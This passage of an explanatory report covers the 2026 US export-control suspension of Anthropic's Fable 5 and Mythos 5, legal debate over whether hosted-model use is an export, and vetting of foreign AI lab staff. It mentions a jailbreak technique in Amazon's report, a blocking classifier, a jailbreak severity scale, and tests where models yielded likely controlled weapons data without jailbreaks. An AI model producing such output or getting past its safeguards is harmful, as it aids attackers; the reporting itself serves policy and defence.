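On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Brown that he was allowing some "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that there were more than 100 of these US institutions, including large companies and government agencies. The permission also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, so the partners did not have to sort staff by nationality.

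The letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, so Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. This sequence makes sense if the main concern was who could use the model, because officials could vet a list of institutions but not the general public. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted that it was unclear how Anthropic had resolved the government's concerns. Lutnick cited "significant progress" and reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations at any time.

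### The terms of 30 June

Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July. The approved US organisations had regained access to Mythos 5, but Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for its other Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

According to Sobhan, Lutnick's letter listed three commitments by Anthropic. The company would look for security risks and address them, cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its word. Anthropic published a longer and more specific list the same day:

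- **Early access.** Government testers get expanded access, before a broad release, to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security. They can test the safeguards as well as the model, with help from Anthropic's staff.
- **Information sharing.** Anthropic tells officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and shares the new safeguards it builds in response. It also joins the Treasury-led clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.
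- **Joint research.** Anthropic sets up teams to work on the government's priorities and provides computing power for official testing.
- **A common standard.** Anthropic works with the government and other developers towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Anthropic also installed the new classifier, which it said blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. However, the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine programming, and CyberScoop expected it to make Fable 5 even harder to use for defensive security work. Moussouris had predicted that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders.

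Anthropic began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. A scale like this might have narrowed the argument on 12 June. By Anthropic's own tests, Amazon's finding would have scored low on what it added to existing tools, and officials who disagreed would have had to say which score was wrong.

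Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a "fragile truce". Most of Anthropic's promises extended work it already did with government testers, and early access resembled the voluntary review in the June executive order. But Anthropic made its promises after losing its best models for more than two weeks, and Lutnick kept the power to take the models away again.

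### Whether the terms bind other developers

The commitments bind only Anthropic. Lutnick's letters applied to Anthropic and two named models, and no published rule extended them to OpenAI, Google or any other developer. The jailbreak scale is voluntary, even for the companies helping to write it.

The government's expectations extended beyond the letters. An official told Axios in June that the administration did not regard other companies' models as national security threats, because none exceeded the level Mythos had set. Any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration first. This helps explain why officials acted against Fable 5 and not GPT-5.5, even though Anthropic found that both could produce the results in Amazon's report. In August, officials called in executives from the largest developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and told them the government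 would review new models, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

A rival with a model as capable as Mythos would therefore have had fewer written obligations than Anthropic, but could have received the same kind of letter. It could copy Anthropic's promises without knowing which of them had persuaded Lutnick, or whether the new classifier had mattered more. At the July hearing, a congressman asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the executive order. He expected the government to write more rules on releasing frontier models, but said he did not think that more regulation "equates to more national security".

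## Is using a hosted model an export?

The June order treated any foreign person's use of a model as an export by Anthropic. If export law supports that interpretation, BIS can stop any American developer from serving foreigners by sending it a letter. If it doesn't, the government needs another legal basis or a new act of Congress. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the order an unprecedented use of export law because it targeted the mere use of a model.

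When a French engineer living in Boston on a temporary work visa questions a model that Anthropic hosts in Virginia, nothing leaves the United States. She is a foreign person under the regulations, however, so Anthropic has exported something to her if the exchange was a deemed export, which is a release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. Otherwise, there was no export.

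### What Commerce can control

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives Commerce power over "items", meaning goods, software or technology. Technology here means know-how, such as a blueprint or a formula. The act defines it as information "necessary for the development, production or use" of something else, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A model therefore doesn't count as "technology" just because it is technically advanced.

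Whether remote use is an export depends on the definitions in BIS's *Part 734*. The June letter cited powers over emerging technology and over exports that could serve foreign military intelligence, but neither makes remote use an export. Under the definitions, for example, letting a foreign person inspect an item is a release only if it "reveals" technology or source code. Not every item covered by the regulations needs a licence. That depends on what the item is, where it is going and who will use it.

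### Software that stays on the server

BIS first considered cloud computing in 2009, when a company asked whether export rules applied to renting out computing power over the internet. BIS (2009) replied that they did not, because the provider did not ship or transmit any goods, software or technology to the user. The provider therefore did not have to ask about its customers' nationality, something Anthropic would have had to do in June to keep serving Americans.

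The 2009 opinion had exceptions. A provider that sent customers restricted software or unpublished technical instructions would be exporting them. An American company also needed a licence for any service it knew would directly help with missiles in certain countries, or with chemical or biological weapons anywhere. So Commerce can regulate some services even when they are not exports, but that power depends on what the provider knows about the customer's purpose.

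DeButts (2014) counts three BIS opinions on the subject. The second, from 2011, concluded that a cloud provider does not export its customers' data merely because foreign IT staff maintain its systems. The third, BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), is the closest to a hosted model. It covered customers who used a finished application in the cloud without downloading it. BIS found no export of software, since users sent data to an American server and received processed data back. Even foreign government agencies could use certain encryption programs this way without a licence.

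On this reasoning, the engineer has not received any software, because the model stays in Virginia. Even if the developer gave her a copy of an ordinary program in Boston, that would not be a deemed export, because deemed exports do not include object code. Downloading the same program in Paris would be an export, because the software would have left the country.

The opinions are not a complete defence for developers. Under the regulations, nobody may rely on an advisory opinion as a determination that an item is subject to them, and BIS could change its position. But all three opinions were still on its website in June 2026, and companies had built their services around them.

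In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend BIS's authority to remote use of controlled items. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, and Mayer Brown both take the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this authority today. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt.

### Technology that the user never sees

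Rozenshtein considers a model's weights the cleanest fit for export law, but an ordinary user of a hosted model never receives them or sees the architecture or source code. The Harvard Law Review cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release, because such access reveals nothing. The Review concludes that treating a prompt and its answer as a release of the model would be "a considerable stretch".

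Export law makes the same distinction for physical equipment. In *EXPORT (EAR 734.2(B)(1) AND ITAR 120.17)*, the University of Pittsburgh tells researchers that a foreign person in the United States can operate a controlled instrument without a licence, but may need one to receive the technology behind it. By analogy, the engineer is operating the model without learning how to build it.

Commerce could reply that a model's answers gradually reveal the model. Distillation relies on this, and Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of using it to extract its models' abilities. But according to Harvard Law Review, a skilled programmer can also reconstruct source code from object code, with difficulty, and the regulations still leave object code out of deemed exports. Distillation is also a weak reason for a ban based on nationality. It might justify action against an account that sends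 millions of suspicious prompts, but one engineer's questions reveal almost nothing about how to build the model.

The regulations also require authorisation for any act that causes a release, including through "access information", such as a password or decryption key. That would clearly cover providing a password to the files that hold the weights. The engineer's account only lets her send prompts, so it gives her no access to the weights.

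### Answers that contain controlled data

The analysis changes if the model's answer is itself technology. Suppose the engineer asks for help with an advanced radar component, and the model writes out unpublished design details covered by the control list. She has received controlled information in writing, and it makes little difference that a model wrote it. BIS allowed for this possibility in 2014, when it said there "may be export of technology" even without an export of software.

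Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel argue in Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* that export law applies to information based on its content, whether it comes from an engineer, a photocopy or a model. The Law Reform Institute worked with a specialist in the State Department's weapons-export rules to test models from four leading American developers. Using plain questions and no jailbreaks, the testers got information from every model that would probably count as controlled weapons data in at least one category. They didn't build anything to check whether the answers were correct, so the tests don't show how useful the information would be.

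It is less clear who the exporter is. In 2009 BIS said that a computing provider was not the exporter of data its customers produced. Khawam and Schnabel argue that an AI developer usually is the exporter, because it decides who can use the model and sets its safeguards. Their view fits hosted models better than the 2009 guidance does. The provider in that guidance rented out machines and could not see which programs customers ran, whereas a developer supplies the model that generates the answer. Civil liability is strict, so a developer could be liable even if a user tricked the model.

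Many answers would not be controlled, because the regulations do not cover published information and models learn largely from public text. But a model can combine scattered facts into something nobody has published, and a private reply to one person is not publication. The model can't easily distinguish controlled answers from uncontrolled ones, because before replying it would have to classify its answer, check whether the same information was already public, and determine the user's nationality and location.

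These distinctions lead to different results for the same engineer:

| What she does in Boston | What reaches her | Is it an export? |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads unpublished weights | The model itself | Probably, as a release of technology |
| Downloads weights that anyone can download | The model itself | No, because the weights are published |
| Sends a prompt and receives an ordinary answer | Text | Probably not |
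| Receives unpublished, controlled technical data in an answer | The data | Probably, though the need for a licence depends on the data and on the rules for France |

### The case for the government

The government can start from the principle, which few lawyers dispute, that export controls cover intangible technology and software. As Loveless argues in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, they always have, and a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. A foreign intelligence officer who gets a working attack from a hosted model does not need to steal the weights.

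Rozenshtein describes how Commerce could justify a ban on access on that basis. The regulations cover technology for developing and using some cyberattack tools, so certain answers from Fable 5 or Mythos 5 could be subject to export controls. If Anthropic's safeguards can't reliably block those answers, and the company can't tell which users are foreign, stopping all foreign use is the only sure way to prevent unlicensed exports. This argument is better than calling every prompt an export because it is based on something of value that the user actually receives.

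The argument does not match the letter very well. Lutnick restricted the models themselves, without naming any controlled answers or the items those answers would help someone build or use. BIS's view of potential access also weighs against treating answers a model has not yet written as releases. The argument also depends on how often the safeguards fail, which Anthropic and the government disagreed about. Finally, the control list exempts vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response, so some of defenders' work with these models may not be controlled.

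The order was also much broader than the danger it described. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce normally uses is-informed letters for exports to specific parties that may be involved in weapons programmes. Fear of Chinese or Russian military intelligence is a weak reason to cut off a French engineer in Boston whom nobody suspects of wrongdoing. Mayer Brown reads the order more narrowly, as an attempt by BIS to control the models' offensive abilities rather than claim authority over AI models generally. If so, the letter's wording was much broader than BIS intended.

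Commerce had better-supported options under existing law, such as controlling the weights or restricting services to customers whom a developer knew to be working on certain weapons. Mayer Brown suggests that it could also publish technical thresholds in 0Y521, a temporary category of the control list. Every developer would then know what worried the government, which would solve the problem of secrecy, but BIS would still have to show that remote use was an export.

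Treasury's sanctions powers cover some services directly, and its Russia sanctions already include certain cloud services. But according to Harvard Law Review, these powers would be an even weaker basis for the June order. The sanctions statute protects the exchange of "informational materials", and Treasury has no direct equivalent of an is-informed letter.

### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech's suit of 23 June was the only known court challenge to the order. The San Jose company, which makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, filed it in the federal district court in Washington and named Lutnick among the defendants. The Next Web reported that Legion's developers included Canadians working from Canada, so the order affected them directly even though the company was American. Anthropic was not a party. It chose to negotiate rather than sue, according to HSF Kramer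 (2026).

Legion asked the court to cancel the order and said it would seek a preliminary injunction to stop its enforcement in the meantime. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) lists three laws that Legion accused the government of exceeding:

- **The Export Control Reform Act.** Legion argued that the act does not let Commerce treat access to a hosted model as a release.
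- **The International Emergency Economic Powers Act.** This is the sanctions statute, and Legion argued that Fable 5 and its answers were protected informational materials.
- **The Administrative Procedure Act.** This law sets the procedures that federal agencies must normally follow and lets courts overturn arbitrary decisions.

The first claim was the most promising. The second had a weakness because Lutnick had relied on export law, which lacks the sanctions statute's protection for informational materials. The export regulations exempt published software and information, but Anthropic had never published the weights.

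No judge ruled on any of this. Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the case once access returned. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) quotes one of its lawyers, who said the case had always been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". The government did not concede the point. Lutnick's announcement, as reported in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, refers to BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. That wording leaves Commerce free to make the same legal claim again.

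### How far courts can review an export order

Legion might have lost even if it had the better interpretation of the law. In the 2018 act, Congress exempted export-control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the rules on public comment and the general right to judicial review. A court therefore can't set aside an export order simply because the agency had poor evidence or explained its decision badly.

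Judges can still hear constitutional claims and claims that an agency has acted entirely outside its powers, though the second kind rarely succeeds. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend export restrictions on a Chinese textile company that Commerce had linked to forced labour. The company argued that the act did not allow restrictions on human rights grounds. The court said it could intervene only if Commerce had plainly violated a clear and specific command in the act.

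That precedent would have bound the judge in Legion's case. Legion would have had to show that Commerce's interpretation was plainly impossible, not just worse than its own. BIS's cloud opinions would have helped, but they were old advice from an agency, not a command from Congress. A judge could have agreed with the Harvard Law Review about the meaning of "release" and still left the order in place.

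In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, Judge Lin could examine the Pentagon's evidence and procedure because the purchasing law did not exclude ordinary judicial review. In an export case, a court might never have considered whether Amazon's jailbreak was serious.

A developer could also ignore an order and, if prosecuted, argue that no export had taken place. Few would try, since a wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

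### The encryption cases of the 1990s

The remaining route is the Constitution, and the closest precedents come from an earlier dispute over encryption software. In the early 1990s the government treated strong encryption programs as munitions and required a licence to send them abroad or post them online. Several people sued, arguing that source code is a form of speech.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper about it. A federal judge in California ruled in 1996 that source code is speech. In 1999 an appeals panel agreed, two to one, that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The panel objected that the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion and lacked firm deadlines and adequate judicial review. In 2000, in *Junger v. Daley*,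 another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

The government won an earlier case in Washington. Philip Karn, an engineer, could freely export a book that contained encryption source code, but not a disk with the same code. The judge upheld the restriction in 1996, reasoning that the government was regulating what the code could do, not the ideas it expressed. The regulations still treat a printed book differently from an electronic copy.

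These cases help opponents of the June order most on procedure. Commerce required permission without publishing criteria or a deadline for a decision, much as it had in Bernstein's case. The engineer in Boston could also argue that the order stopped her from receiving information, and the First Amendment generally protects people inside the United States regardless of citizenship. If she moved to Paris, she would have a much weaker claim of her own.

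The analogy is also poor because Bernstein wanted to publish something he had written for others to read and discuss, while Anthropic keeps its weights secret and sells access to a service. Nobody can read billions of weights to understand an idea. The model's answers look more like speech, but courts have not settled whose speech they are. A judge might also follow the Karn ruling and treat a control on hacking ability as a rule about what a product does.

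Tech Policy Press notes that export rules assume separate transfers of an identifiable item, whereas a hosted model is continuously available. BIS did adapt its rules for encryption on the internet. Under those rules, making certain encryption software available for transfer abroad can be an export. The rules also describe precautions a website can take, such as blocking foreign government addresses and requiring users to acknowledge them. These provisions cover software that users download, and BIS has written nothing similar for models that stay on a server. The precautions are also far easier to follow than an order to check every user's nationality.

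The courts did not fully settle whether the government can control intangible code, though Tech Policy Press says the debates after the encryption suits did. The full appeals court agreed to rehear Bernstein's case, which cancelled the panel's ruling, but Commerce relaxed the encryption rules in January 2000 before the court could decide. Like Legion's, the case ended without a final ruling on the government's power because the government changed its position first.

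## Foreign staff at AI companies

It is doubtful whether a customer who queries a hosted model receives an export, but a developer's own researchers read unpublished source code, discuss training methods with colleagues and sometimes handle the weights. If that material is controlled, showing it to a foreign person is a deemed export, even in a San Francisco office. A rule that bars foreigners from a frontier model therefore also determines which employees can build, test and repair it.

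A company can face this problem even when no rule covers the model itself. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains that employees often work with versions that are more capable and less restricted than the public one. Before a launch, some of them try to get instructions from the model for building a chemical weapon or breaking into a network. If they succeed, the output may contain controlled information, and the company may have exported it to any foreign person running the test.

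### The proposed bar and the June letter

Before President Trump signed the executive order of 2 June, administration officials suggested barring foreign employees of US labs from frontier models. Companies objected, and the order did not include the ban, according to a report in The Information cited by Just Security. The administration never published the proposal, so outsiders can't tell whether it would have covered green-card holders or allowed exceptions.

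Three days after the order, Trump signed a milder measure, NSPM-11, the memorandum on the government's own use of AI. Under it, security agencies work with "willing" companies to protect their models, and the White House listed "assisting with personnel vetting" as one kind of help the agencies may offer. The memorandum does not describe the vetting or direct companies to exclude anyone. Companies might welcome the help, since they can't search intelligence files to learn whether an applicant has worked for a foreign spy agency.

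A week later, in its letter of 12 June, Commerce barred all foreign persons, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This was close to the bar that the industry had kept out of the order, though it applied to only one company and two models. NDTV, citing the New York Times, reported that managers' explanations to staff changed several times. Some employees heard that foreign companies could gain access to the models, while others heard about a serious security flaw. Nearly a week after the letter, many still didn't know why Commerce had sent it.

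Commerce lifted the last of the controls on 30 June, but that settled the matter only for those two models. The Information reported that the letter revived industry-wide fears of a crackdown on foreign staff.

### How many researchers come from abroad

No leading lab publishes the nationalities of its researchers, and the available estimates cover wider groups. Just Security cites estimates from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University and from MacroPolo's Global AI Talent Tracker, which follows researchers who publish papers at major AI conferences.

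| Estimate | Source and date | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| About 70 percent of leading AI researchers based in the US were foreign-born or foreign-educated | CSET, July 2023 | Includes naturalised citizens, green-card holders and Americans who studied abroad |
| 38 percent of researchers who published at leading conferences took their first degree in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier | MacroPolo, conferences of 2024 | Covers authors of papers, not company staff; a Chinese degree does not prove Chinese citizenship |
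| 72 percent of China-educated AI researchers worked at US institutions | MacroPolo, same tracker | Does not show how many worked at frontier labs |

None of these figures measures the share of researchers who are foreign persons under export law. In CSET's group, that share must be below 70 percent and could be far lower, because someone who came to the United States for a doctorate fifteen years ago may well be a citizen now. Judging by these figures, a strict rule would still probably affect a large part of the field, and Chinese citizens would probably make up much of the affected group.

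### Theft and pressure from foreign states

Insiders worry security officials because they already have access that a hacker would have to break in to get. Even a small chance that an employee with access to a model's weights will steal them is serious, because the developer can't recall a stolen copy.

Several prosecutions show why technology companies take the risk seriously. In March 2024 the Justice Department announced charges against Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen who worked at Google. According to the indictment, he moved trade secrets from Google's network to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese AI companies. The Justice Department's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* describes the indictment of three engineers accused of taking secrets from Google and other companies and sending confidential data to places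 that included Iran.

Foreign governments have also recruited existing company employees. The Justice Department's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo* concerns two Twitter employees who gave Saudi officials private information about users, including critics of the Saudi government. The employees' ordinary access to accounts was valuable enough without advanced technical secrets.

A government can also threaten an employee who never intended to spy. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that before its stock market listing in November 2026, Anthropic warned investors that state-backed actors and competitors might pressure its staff. Anthropic also said that people had applied for jobs under false identities and that it expected more such applications.

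Nationality is somewhat relevant to these risks. A government usually has more power over its own citizens than over other people, particularly if their parents or children still live in the country. But it can also bribe or blackmail an American, and an applicant with a false identity may claim to be American. Barring people based on citizenship would reduce one source of risk but not the others.

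### The arrest of an OpenAI engineer

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device in an executive conference room in San Francisco. It was behind a television, plugged into a USB port and wrapped in toilet paper, and its contents were encrypted. On 9 October the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen who had been an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026) summarises the allegations against Alfozan. Prosecutors say cameras filmed him near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to enter it. They say that on 5 October he went in and appeared to look behind the television. The same day, OpenAI's security staff opened a bag in another room and found his wallet, his ID and a similar device. Investigators also say he used his wife's chatbot account to research how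 to build a recorder and encrypt its recordings.

Prosecutors charged him with one count of using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, which carries a maximum penalty of five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026). His trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*.

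Nobody has charged Alfozan with espionage, although officials presented the arrest as a matter of national security. Prosecutors pointed to his frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family and to one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for 12 October. They said the Saudi government had paid for his wife's and son's tickets, and that a member of the Saudi military later rebooked them on another flight. The defence replied that this man was a relative by marriage. Alfozan's lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character" (Forlini, 2026, *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*).

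On 24 November a judge released Alfozan on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* quotes the judge as saying, "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now". Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) quotes a defence motion that says prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft or of work for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that they were still investigating. According to Constantin, OpenAI has seen no evidence that Alfozan stole its code or information about its customers.

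The case is a poor argument for barring foreign persons. Alfozan had lived in the United States for more than a decade and held a green card, according to Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues (2026) in *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies*. The green card meant he was not a foreign person under export law, so an order like the June letter would not have affected his work.

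If the allegations are true, OpenAI's weakness was that an employee could repeatedly enter a room he had no reason to be in. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports, citing five people, that some staff had raised concerns about the company's security even before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Researchers quoted in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) say AI companies need tighter controls on what employees can access.

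### The cost of keeping foreigners out

One argument against excluding foreign researchers is that other countries want to hire them. Just Security identifies China as the main alternative destination. The Chinese government recruits through programmes such as Qiming, has approached leading researchers who have no ties to the country, and aims to be highly competitive for talent by 2035. A researcher whom an American lab turns away could use her general knowledge of how to train models to help a rival lab catch up.

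OpenAI has made a similar argument. In April 2026 Katrina Mulligan, a senior member of its national security team, described foreign hires as a "national strategic asset" and called for a faster route to citizenship for them. Citizenship or a green card would also remove the deemed-export problem, but not a foreign government's power over an employee's relatives.

Nationality rules would also disrupt companies that only use the models. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, told Bloomberg Government that a blunt restriction could split teams, slow software fixes and push people towards workarounds that are harder to detect. For example, an engineer who can't use the approved model might ask a colleague to run her prompts, and the company's records would then show the colleague as the user.

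There is little direct evidence of how many researchers a ban would drive away. The June order lasted 18 days, too short for most people to change jobs or countries, and the workforce figures show where researchers are, not what would make them leave. A ban could still plausibly drive away people who could not do their jobs under it. It is less likely to drive away the rest, since salaries, colleagues and computing power would still attract them to American labs.

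### How a technology control plan works

Defence contractors, chip makers and universities have employed foreign persons around controlled technology for decades. They use technology control plans, which are written rules on which employees may access the technology and under what conditions. BIS expects such a plan to include management commitment, physical security, information security, staff screening, training and regular self-evaluation. Just Security proposes adapting these plans for AI labs.

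**Access tiers.** The lab first identifies the material that could fall under government controls or do serious damage if stolen, and the employees who need it. Most staff need only released models and ordinary code. A smaller group queries unreleased models or tests them for dangerous abilities. A few people can move the raw weights or switch off safeguards. Someone who designs a chat interface should not be able to download the weights, regardless of nationality.

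Screening increases with an employee's access. For most employees, the lab checks immigration status and searches government lists of restricted people and organisations. For those who work with unreleased models, it can also use the weapons-export regulations' test for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel, business ties or continuing contact with their agents or citizens. For the few who can move model weights, Just Security suggests adapting the guidelines for government security clearances, which consider foreign influence and money problems, among other things. The lab would repeat these checks during employment.

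Under this approach, reviewers judge conduct rather than nationality alone, but the two are hard to separate. A researcher from Shanghai who visits her parents every year has the regular travel and continuing contacts that reviewers look for. A fair reviewer would have to ask what leverage those contacts create and what she could take from the company if someone used it against her. Otherwise the review would have much the same effect as a nationality ban but take longer.

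**Logs of prompts and outputs.** Just Security recommends logging what employees ask internal models and what the models answer, because a model can write controlled information that no file contained before. Recording who opened which controlled file, as companies can do in most industries, would miss that information. The logs can discourage misuse, help investigators and provide evidence if the company reports a violation to the government. They also contain sensitive material, so the plan has to restrict who reads them. A foreign person who reviews a controlled answer in the log could receive the same deemed export as the person who asked for it.

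**Licences for single employees.** Some jobs will still expose a foreign person to controlled technology. The lab must then check whether a licence exception applies and, if none does, apply to BIS for a licence for that employee. The application includes her résumé, which officials use to assess the risk that the technology will reach someone else. They can approve the application on condition that the lab follows its control plan. Until they decide, the lab must keep her away from the controlled technology.

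This stage is hardest for Chinese citizens. Existing exceptions let companies release certain technology to citizens of partner countries without a licence, but no comparable exception covers citizens of China, the largest source of elite AI researchers trained abroad. The separate weapons regulations are stricter still, with a policy of denying licences for Chinese citizens. A lab can't always predict whether a model's answer will fall under those regulations. Just Security suggests keeping the affected employees out of tests designed to produce weapons information, while letting them use the models for other work.

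### A lab with 1,000 researchers

This example, which uses invented numbers, shows how much the choice of policy matters. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers, of whom 400 are foreign persons and 600 are citizens, green-card holders or refugees. The lab groups all of them, including Americans, into tiers by level of access and applies the same checks to everyone in a tier.

| Access | Researchers | Foreign persons among them | Time to check each researcher |
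|---|---|---|---|
| Released models and ordinary code | 700 | 280 | 1 hour |
| Unreleased models and tests for dangerous abilities | 250 | 100 | 10 hours |
| Raw weights and safeguard controls | 50 | 20 | 40 hours |

Under a blanket ban on frontier models, all 400 foreign persons lose access on the first day. The lab does not look more closely at the 180 Americans and green-card holders in the two sensitive tiers.

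Under tiered vetting, the checks take 5,200 hours, roughly a year's work for three people. Suppose 40 of the 120 foreign persons in the sensitive tiers would have access to controlled technology, and exceptions cover 25 of them. The lab applies for licences for the other 15 and keeps them away from the controlled part of their work while it waits. Suppose the lab also moves five other people to less sensitive projects because the reviews raise concerns about them. The policy then changes the work of 20 people instead of 400.

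The result depends heavily on the first assumption, that most researchers can work without unreleased models. At a real frontier lab, many may use them every day. If 800 researchers were in the middle tier and only 150 in the lowest, the checks would take about 10,000 hours, and at the same rates the lab would need just over 40 licences. That is much more paperwork, but it would still disrupt the lab far less than removing 400 researchers.

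The comparison measures lost work but not how much theft each policy would prevent. A ban would certainly remove 120 foreign persons from the sensitive tiers, while vetting works only if reviewers recognise a dangerous person. The ban would be safer if nearly all thieves were foreign persons and reviewers were bad at spotting thieves. But vetting also covers people the ban would miss, such as a green-card holder or an American in debt.

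Vetting would not help the lab much if Commerce sent another letter like the one in June. That letter required a licence for access to the models themselves, so all 400 foreign persons would need permission regardless of their tier. A good control plan might persuade officials to grant that permission quickly, perhaps with one letter for the whole staff, as they did for Anthropic on 26 June.

### What employers may ask and whom they may refuse

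Most leading labs are headquartered in California, where a state law, the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act, complicates deep background checks. An employer that uses an outside firm to investigate a person for employment purposes must tell the person in writing what the inquiry covers, get written permission and let the person request a copy of the report.

These rules are awkward for a lab that suspects an applicant of working for a foreign government, because the report could show the applicant what investigators know. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the law can stop companies from checking for foreign influence. But the rules also protect innocent people. A researcher who has been confused with someone of the same name can find the mistake only if she sees the report.

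Just Security suggests that federal agencies could do the sensitive checks under NSPM-11, keep the evidence and give the lab only a recommendation. Congress could also override the state's procedures for a few defined jobs. Either change would make it easier to investigate a suspected spy, but a wrongly rejected applicant would need some other way to appeal.

The Immigration and Nationality Act bars most employers from discriminating by citizenship status when they hire or fire people. It protects citizens, refugees, people with asylum and many green-card holders, but not people on temporary visas. It allows such discrimination where a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it.

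A lab that hired only US citizens as a precaution could break the law. Export rules don't require it to turn away refugees or green-card holders, since neither group counts as foreign persons under those rules. A formal order from the Commerce Department might justify excluding the people it names. An informal request from an official probably would not, which puts a company in a difficult position when the government prefers private calls to published rules.

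A separate law, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, forbids discrimination by national origin and protects workers on temporary visas. The Supreme Court distinguished national origin from citizenship in *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing* (1973), so a lab that declines to wait for a Chinese citizen's licence has a better defence than one that avoids people born in China. The distinction is less clear in hiring than in law. Without a licence exception, managers have a reason to prefer other candidates, and some may start to guess citizenship from a name or a university.

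### What the labs have disclosed

The companies have said more about security in general than about foreign staff. OpenAI hired an FBI veteran, Aristedes Mahairas, as head of corporate security in August 2025, and its board includes Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA. OpenAI has also recruited from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", according to a Financial Times report summarised by Constantin.

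Anthropic told the newspaper that it has strict vetting, access controls and monitoring for insider risks. It has hired people from US intelligence to watch for threats among its staff, and its national security advisory council includes David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

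These measures resemble parts of a technology control plan, especially its physical security and screening. But none of the three companies has published such a plan, said how many foreign persons work on its models, or publicly explained which employees would keep access if Commerce issued another order. It is also unclear who would keep access under narrower limits, such as the NSA's reported request that OpenAI and Anthropic confine their cryptography research to a small team.

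Labs have good reason to keep some of their access rules private, since a detailed list would help a spy choose whom to approach. They could still publish the general criteria for each access tier and a way to challenge a refusal. A Chinese doctoral student with an offer from an American lab can't find out beforehand which projects would be open to her, or what would happen to her job if the next model came under an export order.

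## How developers and customers prepare to lose a model

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 less than five hours after the Commerce Department's letter arrived. Most companies plan for outages that the supplier can repair, but Fable 5 was not broken, and Anthropic had no power to turn it back on. Developers have since had reason to look for ways to avoid such an order or limit its effects, and their customers need ways to keep working during one.

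### Identity checks

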